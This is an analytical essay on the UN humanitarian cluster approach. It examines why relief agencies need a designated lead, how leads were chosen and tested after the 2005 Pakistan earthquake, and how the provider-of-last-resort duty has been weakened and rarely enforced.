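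Specialization, by contrast, has to be planned well in advance, because it takes years to train camp managers or protection officers. Organizations may agree completely about what is needed today and still lack the people to do it. Each has to decide what to train for before it knows what the others will choose. If any of ten organizations could train the camp managers and one would be enough, they face the ten-agency problem again, years before the emergency.

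The argument for advocates comes from settings such as criminal trials, where each side needs a lawyer to press its case. Clusters sometimes compete for shared funds, and a sector with nobody to speak for it may lose out. But organizations that agreed on both the facts and the aim could compare the needs directly. Advocates are useful in competing for funds mostly because organizations disagree or because the budget process rewards whoever argues hardest.

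The remaining reasons, crowding and the choice between equally good plans, apply most directly to well-informed organizations. The people on Goodin's beach may all see the swimmer clearly and know exactly how strong everyone else is, but that knowledge won't stop them from colliding. Both problems arise because no one knows what the others will do. More facts about the village won't cure this kind of ignorance, because until the agencies decide, there is no fact about who is going.

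### Settling it without a lead

The ten agencies do badly partly because nothing in the model distinguishes one from another. Real organizations differ in their mandates, locations and equipment, and they can often use those differences to coordinate.

Regan, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, discussed several ways of doing this. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin without talking to each other, both will usually say "heads". Heads is no better a choice than tails, but it stands out, and each expects the other to notice. In relief work, the agency that stands out may be the one with a warehouse in the next town. Regan thought real situations almost always contain such a cue. If so, the 17% chance that nobody goes is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

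Cues fail when people read them differently. In Darfur, agencies that declined to run camps could point to others who seemed better placed.

The agencies could also rely on precedent. Under the random rule, exactly one agency should go in about one of every three cases of need. Once that happens, the same agency can keep going and the others can keep staying at home. This would work well, but the agencies would then effectively have a lead, even without formally assigning one.

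When organizations can't tell which of several equally good plans the others will choose, they may do better with a worse plan that can't be confused with another. Suppose two agencies can share any of three airfields. Sharing the mediocre one is worth 2, sharing either of the two better ones is worth 3, and using different airfields is worth nothing. If each agency picks one of the better two at random, they will match only half the time, for an expected value of 1.5, so both should use the mediocre one.

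More deliberate methods can do better still:

- An agreed order. The agencies draw up a list, and the first one that is free has to go.
- A shared log. An agency signs up for a need before it sets out, and the others check the log and stay away.
- Conversation. The agencies talk and decide. Diekmann concluded that only with free communication does the volunteer's dilemma have a definite answer about what it is rational to do.

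All of these raise the expected value to 0.8, the same as naming an agency, if they require no resources and everyone uses them properly. This is a strong objection to the claim that organizations need a lead. The model shows that they need some way to break the tie, but not that it has to be an organization with a title.

These methods also assign roles. An agreed order is a list of who is responsible, and with a log, whoever signs first is responsible. But most of the objection remains, because a list does not need an office or a budget.

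A better reply is that each method leaves gaps. A log covers only needs that someone has entered. Two agencies that check it at the same moment may both find that nobody has signed up and both set out, unless signing up gives one of them priority. An agreed order covers only the kinds of need that people anticipated when they set it. Somebody also has to look for needs missing from the log and chase agencies that signed up but never went. Any organization could do this, so each could leave it to the others. A lead agency is most useful for that work, and may matter much less for deciding which of several willing charities sends a truck.

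Conversation takes time. Ten agencies form 45 pairs and seventy form 2,415, so they can't settle every overlap in pairs and need a meeting, which someone has to call. In the ten-agency model, breaking the tie is worth about 0.3 for each need. If the time spent talking about a need is worth more than that, the agencies would do better to leave the choice to chance. Regan similarly argued that agreements are sometimes more trouble than they are worth. With a standing assignment, the agencies hold the discussion once and use the result many times.

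The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a more general argument for decentralization, that markets can take account of far more information than a central authority can. In *Government house utilitarianism*, Goodin accepted this advantage but argued that markets do badly with public goods, with costs that fall on third parties, and with acts that are worth much more when many people perform them together. Relief has the further difficulty that the people who need it usually don't pay for it, so there is no price to show where the need is greatest.

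### When the assigned agency is the wrong one

A fixed assignment can require an agency to act worse than it would have without one. Suppose one agency is responsible for a valley, and a landslide closes the only road in. Another agency has trucks on the far side that could deliver water within an hour. If the second agency stays out because the valley is assigned to the first, people will wait longer for water.

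Goodin answered that special duties get all their force from the general duty behind them, so the general duty can override them in exceptional cases. He thought the community should change an assignment that keeps working badly, but should do so separately from the emergency itself.

That answer is reasonable but incomplete. If every agency judges for itself whether a case is exceptional, three of them may decide at once that the lead has failed and all go, or each may leave it to the other two. This is the problem the assignment was meant to solve. It helps to write the exception into the assignment, for example by agreeing that a named second agency will go if the lead has not confirmed by noon. The lead can also hand over the task, which is a good reason to make it responsible for ensuring that the work gets done rather than for doing it.

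Regan was warier of fixed roles than Goodin. He compared rules to the separate parts in a choral work. Singers who attend only to their own parts can sound fairly decent, but a really good performance requires them to listen to one another. A conductor can help with this but is not enough.

He also warned against plans that assume everyone will cooperate. In one of his examples, a lawn can stand about 100 crossings a year, but people would benefit from taking the short cut on 1,000 occasions. If 500 selfish people will cross and ruin the grass anyway, the other 500 gain nothing by walking around it. A lead agency faces a similar problem with organizations that never joined its cluster. If one of them has already supplied a village, the lead should send its own members somewhere else, even if the village was on their list.

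The assigned agency may also fail to turn up. With the original numbers, naming one agency remains better than leaving the response to chance unless that agency fails more than about 37% of the time, assuming it spends nothing when it fails. That margin is wide, but it depends heavily on the cost of a trip. If a trip cost 0.02 instead of 0.2, a very small amount compared with the harm of an unmet need, the best random rule would send three or four agencies on average and have an expected value of about 0.92. Naming one reliable agency would give 0.98, but the advantage would disappear if it failed more than about 6% of the time.

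The case for a single responsible agency is therefore weakest where missing a need is disastrous and an extra trip costs little, as may often be true when lives are at stake. Even then, the agencies shouldn't leave who goes to chance. If each agency independently fails to arrive one time in ten, naming one to go gives an expected value of 0.88, and naming two to go gives 0.95.

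## What does a lead agency have to do?

A lead agency has to find out what people need in its sector, learn which organizations are already helping, and persuade others to cover the rest, since it can't order them to. The agencies agreed on most of a lead agency's duties between July and December 2005, but after an earthquake in Pakistan that October, they had to try them out before they had finished writing them down.

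### How the agencies divided up the sectors

OCHA's concept note for the IASC in July 2005 gave leads two sets of tasks. Between emergencies, they would build up the sector's staff, supplies and standards, and during an emergency, they would plan and coordinate the response. OCHA preferred one agency to do both, provided it had the technical expertise and could support relief work in every kind of crisis. Where an agency's mandate ruled that out, several would have to share the sector.

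Nine working groups, one for each sector, had just over five weeks to define the lead agency's job and recommend an agency to do it. They produced about 250 pages, which OCHA condensed into the IASC's *Synthesis Report on Cluster Working Groups* (2005). The agency heads approved the leads on 12 September.

The groups looked for agencies with relevant skills and field staff, and most of their choices are easy to explain. WHO was the UN's health agency, WFP already moved food in bulk and could organize transport for others, and UNICEF traditionally led on water. UNHCR had long protected and housed refugees and could do similar work for internally displaced people. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) got early recovery, the first stage of rebuilding. No agency would take on all of telecommunications, so OCHA, UNICEF and WFP split it.

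UNHCR agreed to lead on protection, camps and shelter only in conflicts, not in natural disasters. It would also step aside where its work might undermine the right to seek asylum. For example, a government could turn refugees away on the grounds that UNHCR was already protecting people inside their own country. Because UNHCR had excluded natural disasters, the September agreement left all three sectors without a lead for them. By December, IOM had agreed to lead on camps in natural disasters. For protection, UNHCR, UNICEF and the UN human rights office would decide in each disaster which of them should lead.

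The IFRC took on the shelter cluster, but only as a "convener". According to the IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006), it would coordinate the organizations providing shelter but would not answer to any part of the UN or act as provider of last resort. It refused any obligation that was open-ended or went beyond its own constitution and policies. The Red Cross relies on its independence from the UN as well as from governments, and the International Committee of the Red Cross stayed out of the clusters altogether. Charities working with the shelter cluster may hardly have noticed the difference, since an ordinary lead couldn't give them orders either.

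The agencies left food and refugees out of the cluster system because both already had clear leads. At a meeting in October, WFP's representative argued that clusters were meant to fill gaps, not to cover all relief work. But the agencies didn't apply this rule consistently. The IASC's *Inter-Cluster Working Group Meeting* (2005) records that a WHO official told the same meeting that health had "volunteered" although nobody had identified a gap there. UNICEF was already asking for an education cluster.

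Leaving out food made sense if clusters were meant to repair weak sectors, but staff in the field soon wanted to use them to organize the whole response. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the country team decided to run every sector as a cluster, according to the IASC's *Questions and Answers on the Cluster Approach Implementation Issues* (2006).

Many NGOs felt the UN had made the decision without them. The International Council of Voluntary Agencies (ICVA), a network of NGOs, complained in *What Is All This "Cluster" Talk?* (2005) that the "pie had been cut up by the UN". It objected that Egeland had chosen his solution before the Humanitarian Response Review was final, and that UN agencies had been picked in advance to head the working groups. NGOs had only a small part in these groups, though they had most of the staff and capacity in the field.

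The complaint seems largely fair. Five weeks over the summer left little time to consider organizations outside the UN, and all the agencies approved in September belonged to the UN. But the UN had not arranged everything beforehand, since three sectors ended up with no lead agency in natural disasters.

In December the agency heads considered the IASC's *Action Plan for Implementing Humanitarian Reform* (2005), which proposed starting the cluster approach in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia and Uganda. The plan also included the first general job description for leads within a country. The leads in Pakistan had already been working without one for two months.

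### The first trial, in Pakistan

The earthquake of 8 October 2005 killed more than 75,000 people and left 2.8 million without shelter, according to the *Review of Norwegian Earthquake Assistance to Pakistan 2005 and 2006*. The UN's disaster assessment team, the Humanitarian Coordinator and the UN country team opened clusters for the nine sectors, and saw within hours that they also needed one for education.

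The leads in Pakistan, as the IASC's *South Asia Earthquake Response* (2005) lists them, differed in places from those that the agencies settled on for natural disasters two months later:

| Sector | Lead in Pakistan | Global lead for natural disasters, December 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Camp management | UNHCR | IOM |
| Early recovery | UNDP | UNDP |
| Education | UNICEF | No cluster |
| Food and nutrition | WFP and UNICEF | UNICEF, for nutrition only |
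| Health | WHO | WHO |
| Logistics | WFP | WFP |
| Protection | UNICEF | UNHCR, UNICEF or the UN human rights office |
| Shelter | IOM | IFRC, as convener |
| Telecommunications | OCHA and WFP | OCHA, UNICEF and WFP |
| Water and sanitation | UNICEF | UNICEF |

Agencies still improvised despite having a list of leads. IOM stepped in on shelter while talks with the IFRC were under way, and UNHCR ran the camp cluster although it had declined to commit to doing so in natural disasters.

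Three accounts describe how the leads did their work. OCHA, which was helping to run the system, wrote the first after six weeks. The second is the IASC's *Real-Time Evaluation of the Application of the Cluster Approach* (2006), for which eight people from several agencies spent ten days in Pakistan (WFP, 2006). The third is *The Evolving UN Cluster Approach in the Aftermath of the Pakistan Earthquake*, which the charity ActionAid based on interviews in February and March 2006. All three are better evidence of coordinators' difficulties than of survivors' gains.

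### Opening a cluster and finding someone to run it

The IASC's 2006 guidance assigns 13 responsibilities to a cluster lead at the country level. Its 2015 reference module on cluster coordination groups much the same work into six functions, from supporting the delivery of aid to advocacy. In practice, the work begins once the Humanitarian Coordinator has proposed the clusters and their leads, which should happen within 24 hours of a sudden disaster if possible.

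In Pakistan, this early start also helped the government. Its Federal Relief Commission organized itself into matching clusters, so an official dealing with water, for example, knew who to call at UNICEF.

Next, the lead agency has to name a coordinator. In the first ten days in Pakistan, the agencies removed several coordinators or agreed to their requests to step down. These coordinators knew their subjects, such as health or logistics, but couldn't run a meeting well enough, according to the IASC's *Emerging Issues Based on Experience of Implementing the Cluster Approach* (2005), which OCHA wrote after six weeks. OCHA warned that without this skill "the entire approach could fail".

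Lead agencies had to run a lot of meetings. The organizers had expected to hold them only in the capital, Islamabad, but soon also needed them in the earthquake zone. With ten clusters in six places, they had 60 regular meetings. NGOs told ActionAid that meetings were too long and too frequent, and some preferred to spend the time in the field. Under the 2006 guidance, leads should not demand too many meetings, especially of small organizations.

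### Mapping the work and finding gaps

Once a cluster is meeting, the lead has to learn what its members are doing, usually through a shared table called Who does What Where, or 3W. Each row lists an organization, an activity and a place. Members report their own work, the lead combines the reports for its sector, and OCHA helps combine them across sectors. The *Operational Guidance on Responsibilities of Cluster/Sector Leads and OCHA in Information Management* covers sharing this information, among other duties.

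The table becomes useful when the lead compares it with an assessment of needs. Suppose 1,000 families in a valley need tents. One charity reports that it has delivered 600, and another plans to deliver 300, so the lead looks for someone to bring 100 more. But if the second charity's lorries never arrive, the valley is 400 tents short. If a group that doesn't attend the cluster has already handed out 400, the valley needs no more tents. The lead therefore has to record plans separately from deliveries and send somebody to check what families have received.

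Cluster leads in Pakistan had trouble coordinating assessments and combining their members' data. Organizations were still repeating one another's assessments, and OCHA suggested creating a new cluster just to collect them. Members also submitted data in different formats. ActionAid recommended agreeing on a single format, keeping databases up to date and resurveying areas to check what organizations had reported.

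Local officials often lacked the information as well. Officials in Battagram, one of the affected districts, told a local NGO that they didn't know what it was doing, although it was working within a cluster. Muzaffarabad's district government first attended a water and sanitation meeting in late February 2006, more than four months after the earthquake, and asked who was doing what, and where.

A gap can also be hard to see in a table that covers a whole sector. In the first week in Muzaffarabad, children were emptying bottles of mineral water into a barrel for washing. ActionAid took this to mean that people had too much drinking water and not enough water for anything else. A record that counted only litres delivered might not have shown that shortage.

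The limits of a cluster's job also affect which gaps it finds. In Pakistan the camp cluster covered only sites with 50 or more tents and road access. The rule is understandable, since a small staff can help more people at large sites that lorries can reach, but it left out small groups of tents and settlements high in the mountains. People there could still get help from the health or shelter clusters, but no camp manager was responsible for each site as a whole.

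The number of people this affected is uncertain. UNHCR (2006) estimated that 183,000 people were living in some 376 camps. UNHCR's *Regular check-ups safeguard conditions in Pakistan's quake camps* reports that the agency was at one point helping in 144 camps with about 140,000 people. If the two counts date from about the same time, which they may not, the other 232 camps held around 43,000 people, or fewer than 200 each on average. Fifty tents would hold perhaps 250 to 300 people, so many of these camps were probably too small for the rule.

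*Seeking out the spontaneous camps in Pakistan* (Tan, 2005) described UNHCR staff driving up rough tracks and hiking long distances in search of improvised camps. But all the camps together held only about 7% of the people who had lost their shelter. One person told ActionAid that political and religious groups outside the clusters had helped many people at high altitude. A 3W would have missed that work, which took place in the same areas that the camp rule left out.

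### Getting organizations to fill the gaps

A lead agency that finds a gap has to ask another organization to fill it. The working groups had given leads no authority to "direct or supervise" other agencies, and the 2006 guidance makes organizations accountable to the lead only for commitments they have made. So the lead usually shows a suitable organization the gap, gets a commitment to fill it, and follows up. The question of a provider of last resort arises only if no organization agrees.

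It helps if the lead agency has something to offer other organizations. In Pakistan, the cluster heads decided together which relief goods to transport first, and OCHA thought this greatly sped up delivery. Organizations that needed cargo space had a practical reason to follow the clusters' priorities. The clusters also brought in the army, which provided more than 120 teams to help rebuild shelters before winter. No lead could command the army, but the clusters could tell it where its people and transport were needed.

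Control over funding would have given leads more influence. OCHA wanted donors to fund only projects that clusters had approved. But donors' representatives came to meetings irregularly and had no power to decide on funding. Most donors told ActionAid that they would keep sending money wherever they thought it worked best.

Some cluster heads in Pakistan wanted attendance at meetings to be mandatory. ActionAid doubted that NGOs would accept this, although they were willing to come to meetings they found useful. One cluster head preferred to talk about "coherence" because some NGOs did not want anybody to coordinate them. Cluster heads depend on persuasion, so they have to consider how their requests sound to NGOs.

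It is unclear how much of the relief effort the clusters reached. OCHA wrote that all activity went through them, but most of the people ActionAid interviewed guessed that about half took place outside them, and one international NGO put it at 80%. Although these are guesses, they are more believable than OCHA's claim, because coordinators mostly see the work that people bring to their meetings, and Edhi, Pakistan's largest locally funded charity, took no part in the clusters.

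The lead also gets members to agree on common standards, such as how to insulate a shelter, and makes sure they know the existing ones. This is easier to do by persuasion, because most organizations would rather use a good design than invent their own. The clusters in Pakistan gave some useful technical advice, but they took so long to agree on guidance that some organizations went ahead without it. If a shared standard is wrong, many organizations can also end up making the same mistake. A Kashmiri NGO said that the tents collapsed after the first snowfall, and that it had warned they would not stand up to snow.

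### Raising money, reporting and closing down

Leads help to write joint appeals to donors. In Pakistan the clusters put together the first emergency appeal, and the UN country team gave final approval. Each lead was therefore asking for money for its whole sector and for its own programmes at the same time. The real-time evaluators saw a possible conflict of interest but concluded that leads should be free to raise money for both. Under the 2006 guidance, leads should press donors to fund other members' priority work. This helps, but it depends on the lead being fair to its competitors.

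The lead reports to the Humanitarian Coordinator on the sector as a whole. Agencies found this difficult. At the October meeting, an OCHA official had to remind the people chairing clusters to report on the cluster's work and not just the lead agency's progress. Reporting by cluster also made individual agencies less visible, which their headquarters took some time to accept. An agency that relies on its reputation to raise money gives up some credit when it describes a success as the cluster's.

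Finally, the lead has to plan how the cluster will end or hand over its work. The 2006 guidance calls for a transition strategy, but in Pakistan the planning came late. Four months after the earthquake, many people assumed the clusters would continue in some form, and a plan for working under government leadership was only starting to take shape. Meanwhile, the army set its own deadline of 31 March for closing the camps, later moved to 10 April. Andrew MacLeod, who ran operations at the UN's coordination centre there, wrote in Forced Migration Review that the clusters had begun as an "ad hoc experiment" and were ending the same way.

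### What makes a lead effective

The first full evaluation of the clusters, *Cluster Approach Evaluation* (Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues, 2007), found that some did much better than others. It drew on interviews with more than 400 people and 334 survey replies. Where a cluster did badly, people generally blamed a lead agency that had little capacity on the ground or a coordinator who lacked the skills for the job. These opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison of similar clusters under different leads, but they fit what happened in Pakistan.

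**Presence on the ground** gives a lead its own knowledge of an area and staff who can act. It is a good reason to depart from the global list. For example, UN-Habitat, the UN agency for housing and cities, led on shelter after typhoons in the Philippines, and UNICEF did so in Uganda. But presence isn't enough if the staff who attend meetings can't make decisions. In Pakistan, staff at meetings in the earthquake zone often had to refer decisions to agency heads in Islamabad, and communication between the two was poor.

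A lead also needs **a full-time coordinator**. ActionAid found that cluster heads in Pakistan were doing two full-time jobs, one for the agency and one for the cluster, with little support. They were also replaced often, so some local NGOs had to keep briefing new ones. The real-time evaluators met staff who agonized over separating the two roles, and heard that agencies' own priorities drove some clusters as much as the sector's needs did. The 2006 guidance said only that full-time leads "may" be necessary in some cases, which looks too weak given the experience in Pakistan.

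**Seniority** matters because a coordinator has no formal power over members. Some of the staff running clusters in Pakistan lacked personal authority and leadership experience, which the evaluators called a significant hindrance. A senior coordinator can more easily get a general or a charity's director to listen, and can commit the lead agency's staff or supplies without waiting for permission. Coordinators also need skill, though, because promoting an expert who can't run a meeting won't make them much better at it.

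According to the real-time evaluators, clusters in Pakistan also performed well when their leads had a designated government official to work with, while others struggled until they found one. Pakistan had a functioning state and an army with lorries and helicopters, so leads could achieve a good deal by persuading one powerful partner. Leads in a civil war often have no such partner, or have one that is driving people from their homes.

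## What happens when nobody fills a gap?

When no other organization will fill a critical gap, the lead agency is responsible for filling it as provider of last resort. Lead agencies have rarely acted on this commitment, and nobody has had much power to make them.

### How the commitment acquired conditions

The original proposal to the agency heads called for each lead to be the "first point of assistance" in its sector as well as the provider of last resort. The job description that the IASC circulated in December 2005 made leads responsible for acting as provider of last resort "to meet agreed priority needs". It set no conditions about access, security or funding. But it included a promise to help leads raise money, so the agencies evidently expected to need that help.

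In November 2006 the IASC called the commitment to act as provider of last resort "critical to the cluster approach", but said in the same paragraph that leads would do their utmost subject to "unimpeded access, security, and availability of funding". The IASC's *Operational Guidance on the Concept of 'Provider of Last Resort'* (2008) repeated that passage and added, more firmly, that a lead "must be ready" to ensure that services reach people.

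Suppose a camp has no latrines, and the water cluster agrees that this is a critical gap. UNICEF, the cluster lead, asks every suitable member to dig them. If they all decline, UNICEF may have to dig them itself or pay somebody else to. If it can't get the money, it doesn't have to build them, but it must keep working with the Humanitarian Coordinator and donors to find funds. If soldiers have closed the road, it must keep pressing for access and explain why nobody has come.

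The wording has changed several times:

| Date | What the lead has to do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Act as provider of last resort | Agreed priority needs |
| November 2006 | Its utmost; it "may need to" commit itself to filling the gap | Access, security, funding |
| June 2008 | "Must be ready" to ensure services | The same three, and the cluster must have identified the gap |
| 2011 | As in 2008 | As in 2008, and the gap must appear in the country's response plan |

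The 2011 change appears on the IASC's web page for its *Operational Guidance on Responsibilities of Cluster/Sector Leads and OCHA in Information Management*. The change protects a lead from members who might vote to give it an expensive task, because the Humanitarian Coordinator leads the work on the plan. But it also means that the commitment doesn't cover needs the plan leaves out.

Both the firmer and the softer wording are still in use. IOM's emergency manual uses "must be ready", while OCHA's *The Cluster Approach* (2012) and UNHCR's 2025 emergency handbook use "may need to". Official guidance therefore differs on how firmly a lead is committed.

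Each condition is reasonable on its own. An agency that depends on voluntary contributions can't promise unlimited spending, and it shouldn't send staff into gunfire. But gaps often persist for these same reasons. *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report* (Steets, Grünewald and colleagues, 2010) listed missing information, lack of resources, and insecurity or political barriers as causes of gaps. A lead can deal with missing information by telling its members about the need, but the conditions excuse it from acting when the cause is lack of resources, insecurity or political barriers.

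The promise of a "provider of last resort" is much smaller than the phrase suggests. It covers only gaps where money and access are available but every other organization turns the job down, as when agencies declined to run camps in Darfur.

### Why protection and shelter are different

By December 2005 the agencies had accepted that no single agency could be the last resort for protection, camp management or early recovery, because each of these clusters overlaps with several others. A camp manager required to fill every gap would need the capacity of every other lead. Under the 2008 guidance, leads for sectors such as water keep that duty for their own sector inside camps. If a camp run by UNHCR has no clean water, UNICEF is still the last resort.

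For protection, the IASC split the duty to act as provider of last resort by subject. UNICEF covered children, for example, and the UN Mine Action Service covered mines. Two agencies shared gender-based violence, and another two shared the rule of law. Each agency was to carry out the duty in its own area, under the overall protection lead and as the country's protection cluster agreed. When two agencies share an area, each can expect the other to act, which brings back some of the original problem. The IASC told leads that share a cluster in a country to define their respective duties clearly.

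Some protection gaps also have little to do with how agencies divide the work. A water agency with money and a passable road can deliver water, but a protection agency with the same advantages can't make a militia stop its attacks. It can document them, help survivors and argue with commanders. For some gaps, all the lead can do is keep speaking up and explain why people are still in danger, as the 2006 guidance requires of every lead that can't fill a gap.

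The humanitarian reset is changing this arrangement. Child protection, gender-based violence and mine action are joining a single protection cluster, according to the Global Protection Cluster, and housing and land rights are moving to the shelter cluster. The agencies will need to settle, for instance, which of them is the provider of last resort for mine clearance now that it no longer has its own place in the structure.

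The commitment for shelter is narrower still, because the Global Shelter Cluster applied it only to emergency needs, not to longer-term housing. The IFRC, which had refused the last-resort duty, promised only to do its "utmost" within its resources and the limits of access and security. Once the IASC had attached its own conditions to the duty, the ordinary cluster leads were promising something quite similar. The main difference was that they, unlike the IFRC, answered to the Humanitarian Coordinator for it.

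In its *SAG Meeting Notes* (2025), the shelter cluster's advisory group called the new joint leads, IOM and the IFRC, "Cluster Lead Agencies". Agencies with that title normally have a duty to act as provider of last resort. Unless the IFRC has changed its position, IOM would have to carry that duty alone.

### How often leads have acted on it

The 2007 evaluation found no case of a lead acting as provider of last resort, or of a country team calling on one to do so. Stoddard and colleagues saw unfilled local gaps in every country they studied, with huge ones in Somalia. The leads pressed donors for more money and looked for other organizations to do the work, with mixed success, but did not use their own budgets. A few coordinators said their agency could not fill the larger gaps.

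Part of the problem was that nobody had defined when the duty applied. The agencies had set no threshold for how severe a need had to be or how many people it had to affect, and no procedure for invoking the duty. A lead could therefore leave a gap open without formally refusing to fill it.

The lack of cases does not mean that the leads did nothing. During droughts in Somalia, UNICEF saw that its water programmes were missing some areas and recruited more local NGOs. That could count as ordinary coordination or as a lead ensuring that a gap was filled. The two are hard to tell apart because a lead may meet its duty through another organisation.

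Three years later, 26% of respondents to a survey by Steets and colleagues said they had experienced a situation in which a lead acted as provider of last resort. Because the figure counts respondents, several may have had the same event in mind, and with no agreed threshold they may have counted different things. Steets and colleagues concluded that leads rarely used their own resources to fill critical gaps. Most appealed to donors instead, which made them "advocates of last resort". This was consistent with the 2008 guidance, so a lead could follow the guidance even if the gap remained unfilled.

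### Why reserves matter

UNICEF and WFP could do more because they had money or goods available before a donor agreed to fund a particular gap. UNICEF could draw on emergency budget lines, borrow from its regular programmes and open its emergency stocks. WFP had an "immediate response account", which the food, logistics and telecommunications clusters could use for start-up costs. A reserve lets an agency begin work and ask donors to replace the money afterwards. Without one, the agency has to find a donor first, and in an emergency that delay may cause much of the harm.

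WFP's position in logistics and telecommunications is also unusual. As the lead, it acts as the main provider where necessary, rather than the provider of last resort, so it doesn't have to wait for everyone else to decline.

Other leads had some access to shared money. In late 2005 the agencies were setting up the Central Emergency Response Fund, a grant fund with an initial target of $250 million. They planned for it to pay out within four days of a crisis developing, and leads could apply to it for common services. But people Stoddard and colleagues interviewed in 2007 still saw a need for more money, and one suggestion was a separate fund for the provider of last resort, either inside each agency or linked to an existing fund. In 2010 several countries had small emergency funds of their own, but organizations often used these for individual projects and only sometimes for critical gaps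 in a cluster.

A dedicated fund looks like the most practical way to get leads to honour the commitment. A lead with such a fund could no longer cite lack of money as a reason for leaving a gap that the fund could cover. The fund would not help with blocked roads, and it could pay only for modest gaps. Steets and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect leads to cover major ones.

### The commitment since 2025

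The last-resort duty still exists on paper. UNHCR included it in its handbook in August 2025, five months after the reset began. Chaiban and Waaijman did not mention it in their proposal for simplifying the clusters, but this probably means little, because the duty has always been separate from the six core functions they wanted to keep.

Well-documented later cases of a lead invoking the duty are hard to find, and conditions have become less favourable to it. A shortage of funds left almost two thirds of people in dire need without assistance, according to Development and Cooperation's *The UN's plan for humanitarian action in times of dwindling funds*. With a shortfall that large, the funding condition can excuse a lead from most of what it might have to do. Country teams have also been cutting their plans back to the most urgent needs, and under the 2011 wording, the commitment no longer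 covers any need they drop.

Closing a cluster removes the duty more completely. Under the procedure in IASC (2024), a cluster transfers its leadership and accountability to other bodies, such as a government ministry, or phases out its functions. This can be a return to normal, since a government has the primary responsibility for its people. Closure is riskier for protection, especially where officials are themselves a threat, and the IASC allows international leadership to continue for critical issues of that kind.

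### Why coordinators could rarely replace a lead

A Humanitarian Coordinator is supposed to hold the cluster leads in a country to their duties. Stoddard and colleagues found no coordinator who had shown the ability to replace a poorly performing lead. They also found that, on the whole, coordinators had no way to evaluate a sector and the agencies' country heads did not have cluster duties in their job descriptions, although WFP had begun writing logistics duties into its officers' terms of reference. By 2010, country heads' terms of reference still did not usually include cluster duties.

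According to Steets and colleagues, accountability requires a standard for judging behaviour, information about what somebody did, and the ability to reward or punish them for it. Humanitarian Coordinators were short of all three.

Humanitarian Coordinators had no clear standard for the last-resort duty, because nobody had decided when it applied. They also had trouble getting reliable information. A cluster coordinator reported through the head of the lead agency, who often knew little about the cluster and had an obvious interest in how its performance looked. OCHA collected information separately but had no formal authority over the cluster coordinators. Many Humanitarian Coordinators also held one or two other UN posts in the same country, and often had little background in relief work.

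A coordinator could complain to the Emergency Relief Coordinator about an agency that failed in its duties, but could not dismiss the agency's staff or cut its budget. Even a coordinator with the power to remove a lead would have needed another agency with enough staff and money to take over, and many sectors may not have had one.

### The exception in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

Of the six countries in the 2010 evaluation, only the Democratic Republic of the Congo had a Humanitarian Coordinator who could actively press cluster leads to do their job. Steets and colleagues attributed this to OCHA, which unofficially assessed the clusters twice a year and shared the results with the coordinator. The coordinator could then raise specific failings with an agency's head, who could no longer rely on knowing more about the cluster.

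A strong coordinator and clearly defined roles for the coordinating bodies probably helped too. The country was also the only one of the six to receive a significant share of its aid through a pooled fund, which donors pay into jointly. Agencies that hope for money from such a fund have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who run the response, though the evaluators did not name this as a cause.

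There is no report that the coordinator replaced a lead there. The case suggests that good information can make an official with little power more effective, at least when the official is capable and the agencies are willing to listen.

The reset has produced proposals to strengthen coordinators elsewhere. Chaiban and Waaijman wanted cluster coordinators to have a second, weaker reporting line straight to the Humanitarian Coordinator, which would deal with part of the information problem. They warned that Humanitarian Coordinators might lack the capacity to manage this, or might give the clusters tasks that the country team had not agreed to. They also proposed measuring how well lead agencies open, close and hand over clusters, but not whether they fill gaps.

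*The Humanitarian Reset Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* (2025), a summary of consultations with coordinators, NGOs and UN bodies, recommends bolder changes. All UN bodies in a response would report to the Humanitarian Coordinator on operations, and the coordinator would have authority over shared funds and so could withhold money. The recommendations reflect trends in the discussions and not a consensus, and the changes need the agreement of the agencies that would lose independence, among others.

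### Peer review in place of authority

Organizations in a cluster partly made up for the coordinators' weakness by checking one another. Members commented on each other's project proposals before these went into a joint appeal or to a pooled fund, which improved the projects and removed some duplication. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, organizations presented their activities to the cluster, and the discussion helped prevent bad practices. In Haiti, members demanded more commitment and better leadership from the lead agencies.

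Peers are better placed than a distant official to tell when a lead's account is wrong, because they work in the same places. But they are not always free to complain. Some clusters, especially those led by WFP, UNHCR and sometimes UNICEF, consisted mainly of organizations the lead paid to carry out its programmes. An NGO is unlikely to accuse its funder, in front of others, of neglecting a district. Some NGOs declined to share in running a cluster partly because they wanted to remain free to challenge the lead.

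Clusters were also reluctant to police their members. Steets and colleagues found no cluster with a system for checking whether members kept to agreed standards, partly because coordinators thought enforcement would conflict with partnership. Peer review worked best for improving plans and was much less suited to forcing an agency to spend its own money on a gap.

### Returning the task to the lead or to everyone

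Under the provider of last resort rule, a task that the other organizations decline returns to the lead. Goodin's residual duty applies when the lead itself fails, and returns the task to everyone else. A complete arrangement would need both, but the clusters have only the first. If the lead can't act either, it has to appeal to the government, the Humanitarian Coordinator and donors for "appropriate action" by "the relevant parties". In effect the duty goes back to everyone, and no particular organization is assigned to act next.

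Returning a task to the lead makes clear who is responsible for it, but the lead often fails for the same reasons as everybody else. Suppose members decline to fill one critical gap in five, and the lead is unable to fill one in five. Only 4% of critical gaps would stay open if the two kinds of failure were unrelated, but 20% would if the same shortage of money or closed road stopped everyone. In many crises the true figure is probably closer to 20%, because lack of money or access is so often the obstacle.

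A lead agency with little presence in an area is less likely to persuade a member to fill a gap and is also badly placed to fill it alone. A back-up is therefore more useful if it differs from the lead, for example a local organization that can pass a checkpoint closed to the UN. The back-up would need money and would have to agree to the role in advance.

### Does naming a lead make others hold back?

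Goodin's worry about onlookers and the lifeguard applies to clusters too, since an NGO that sees a gap may assume the lead agency will deal with it.

No study seems to have tested this directly in relief work, but the nearest evidence points mostly the other way. Some people involved in the clusters told Stoddard and colleagues that cluster leadership had increased "peer pressure" on organizations to look for gaps and fill them. These were opinions, and nobody compared similar areas with and without a lead, but they don't suggest that members were standing back.

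NGOs in Somalia had a different complaint. In a September 2006 letter to the UN official Eric Laroche, they objected to how the UN was applying the cluster approach. According to Stoddard and colleagues, they thought the UN was pushing the last-resort duty onto them in a dangerous setting, without paying to start new operations or build up local organizations.

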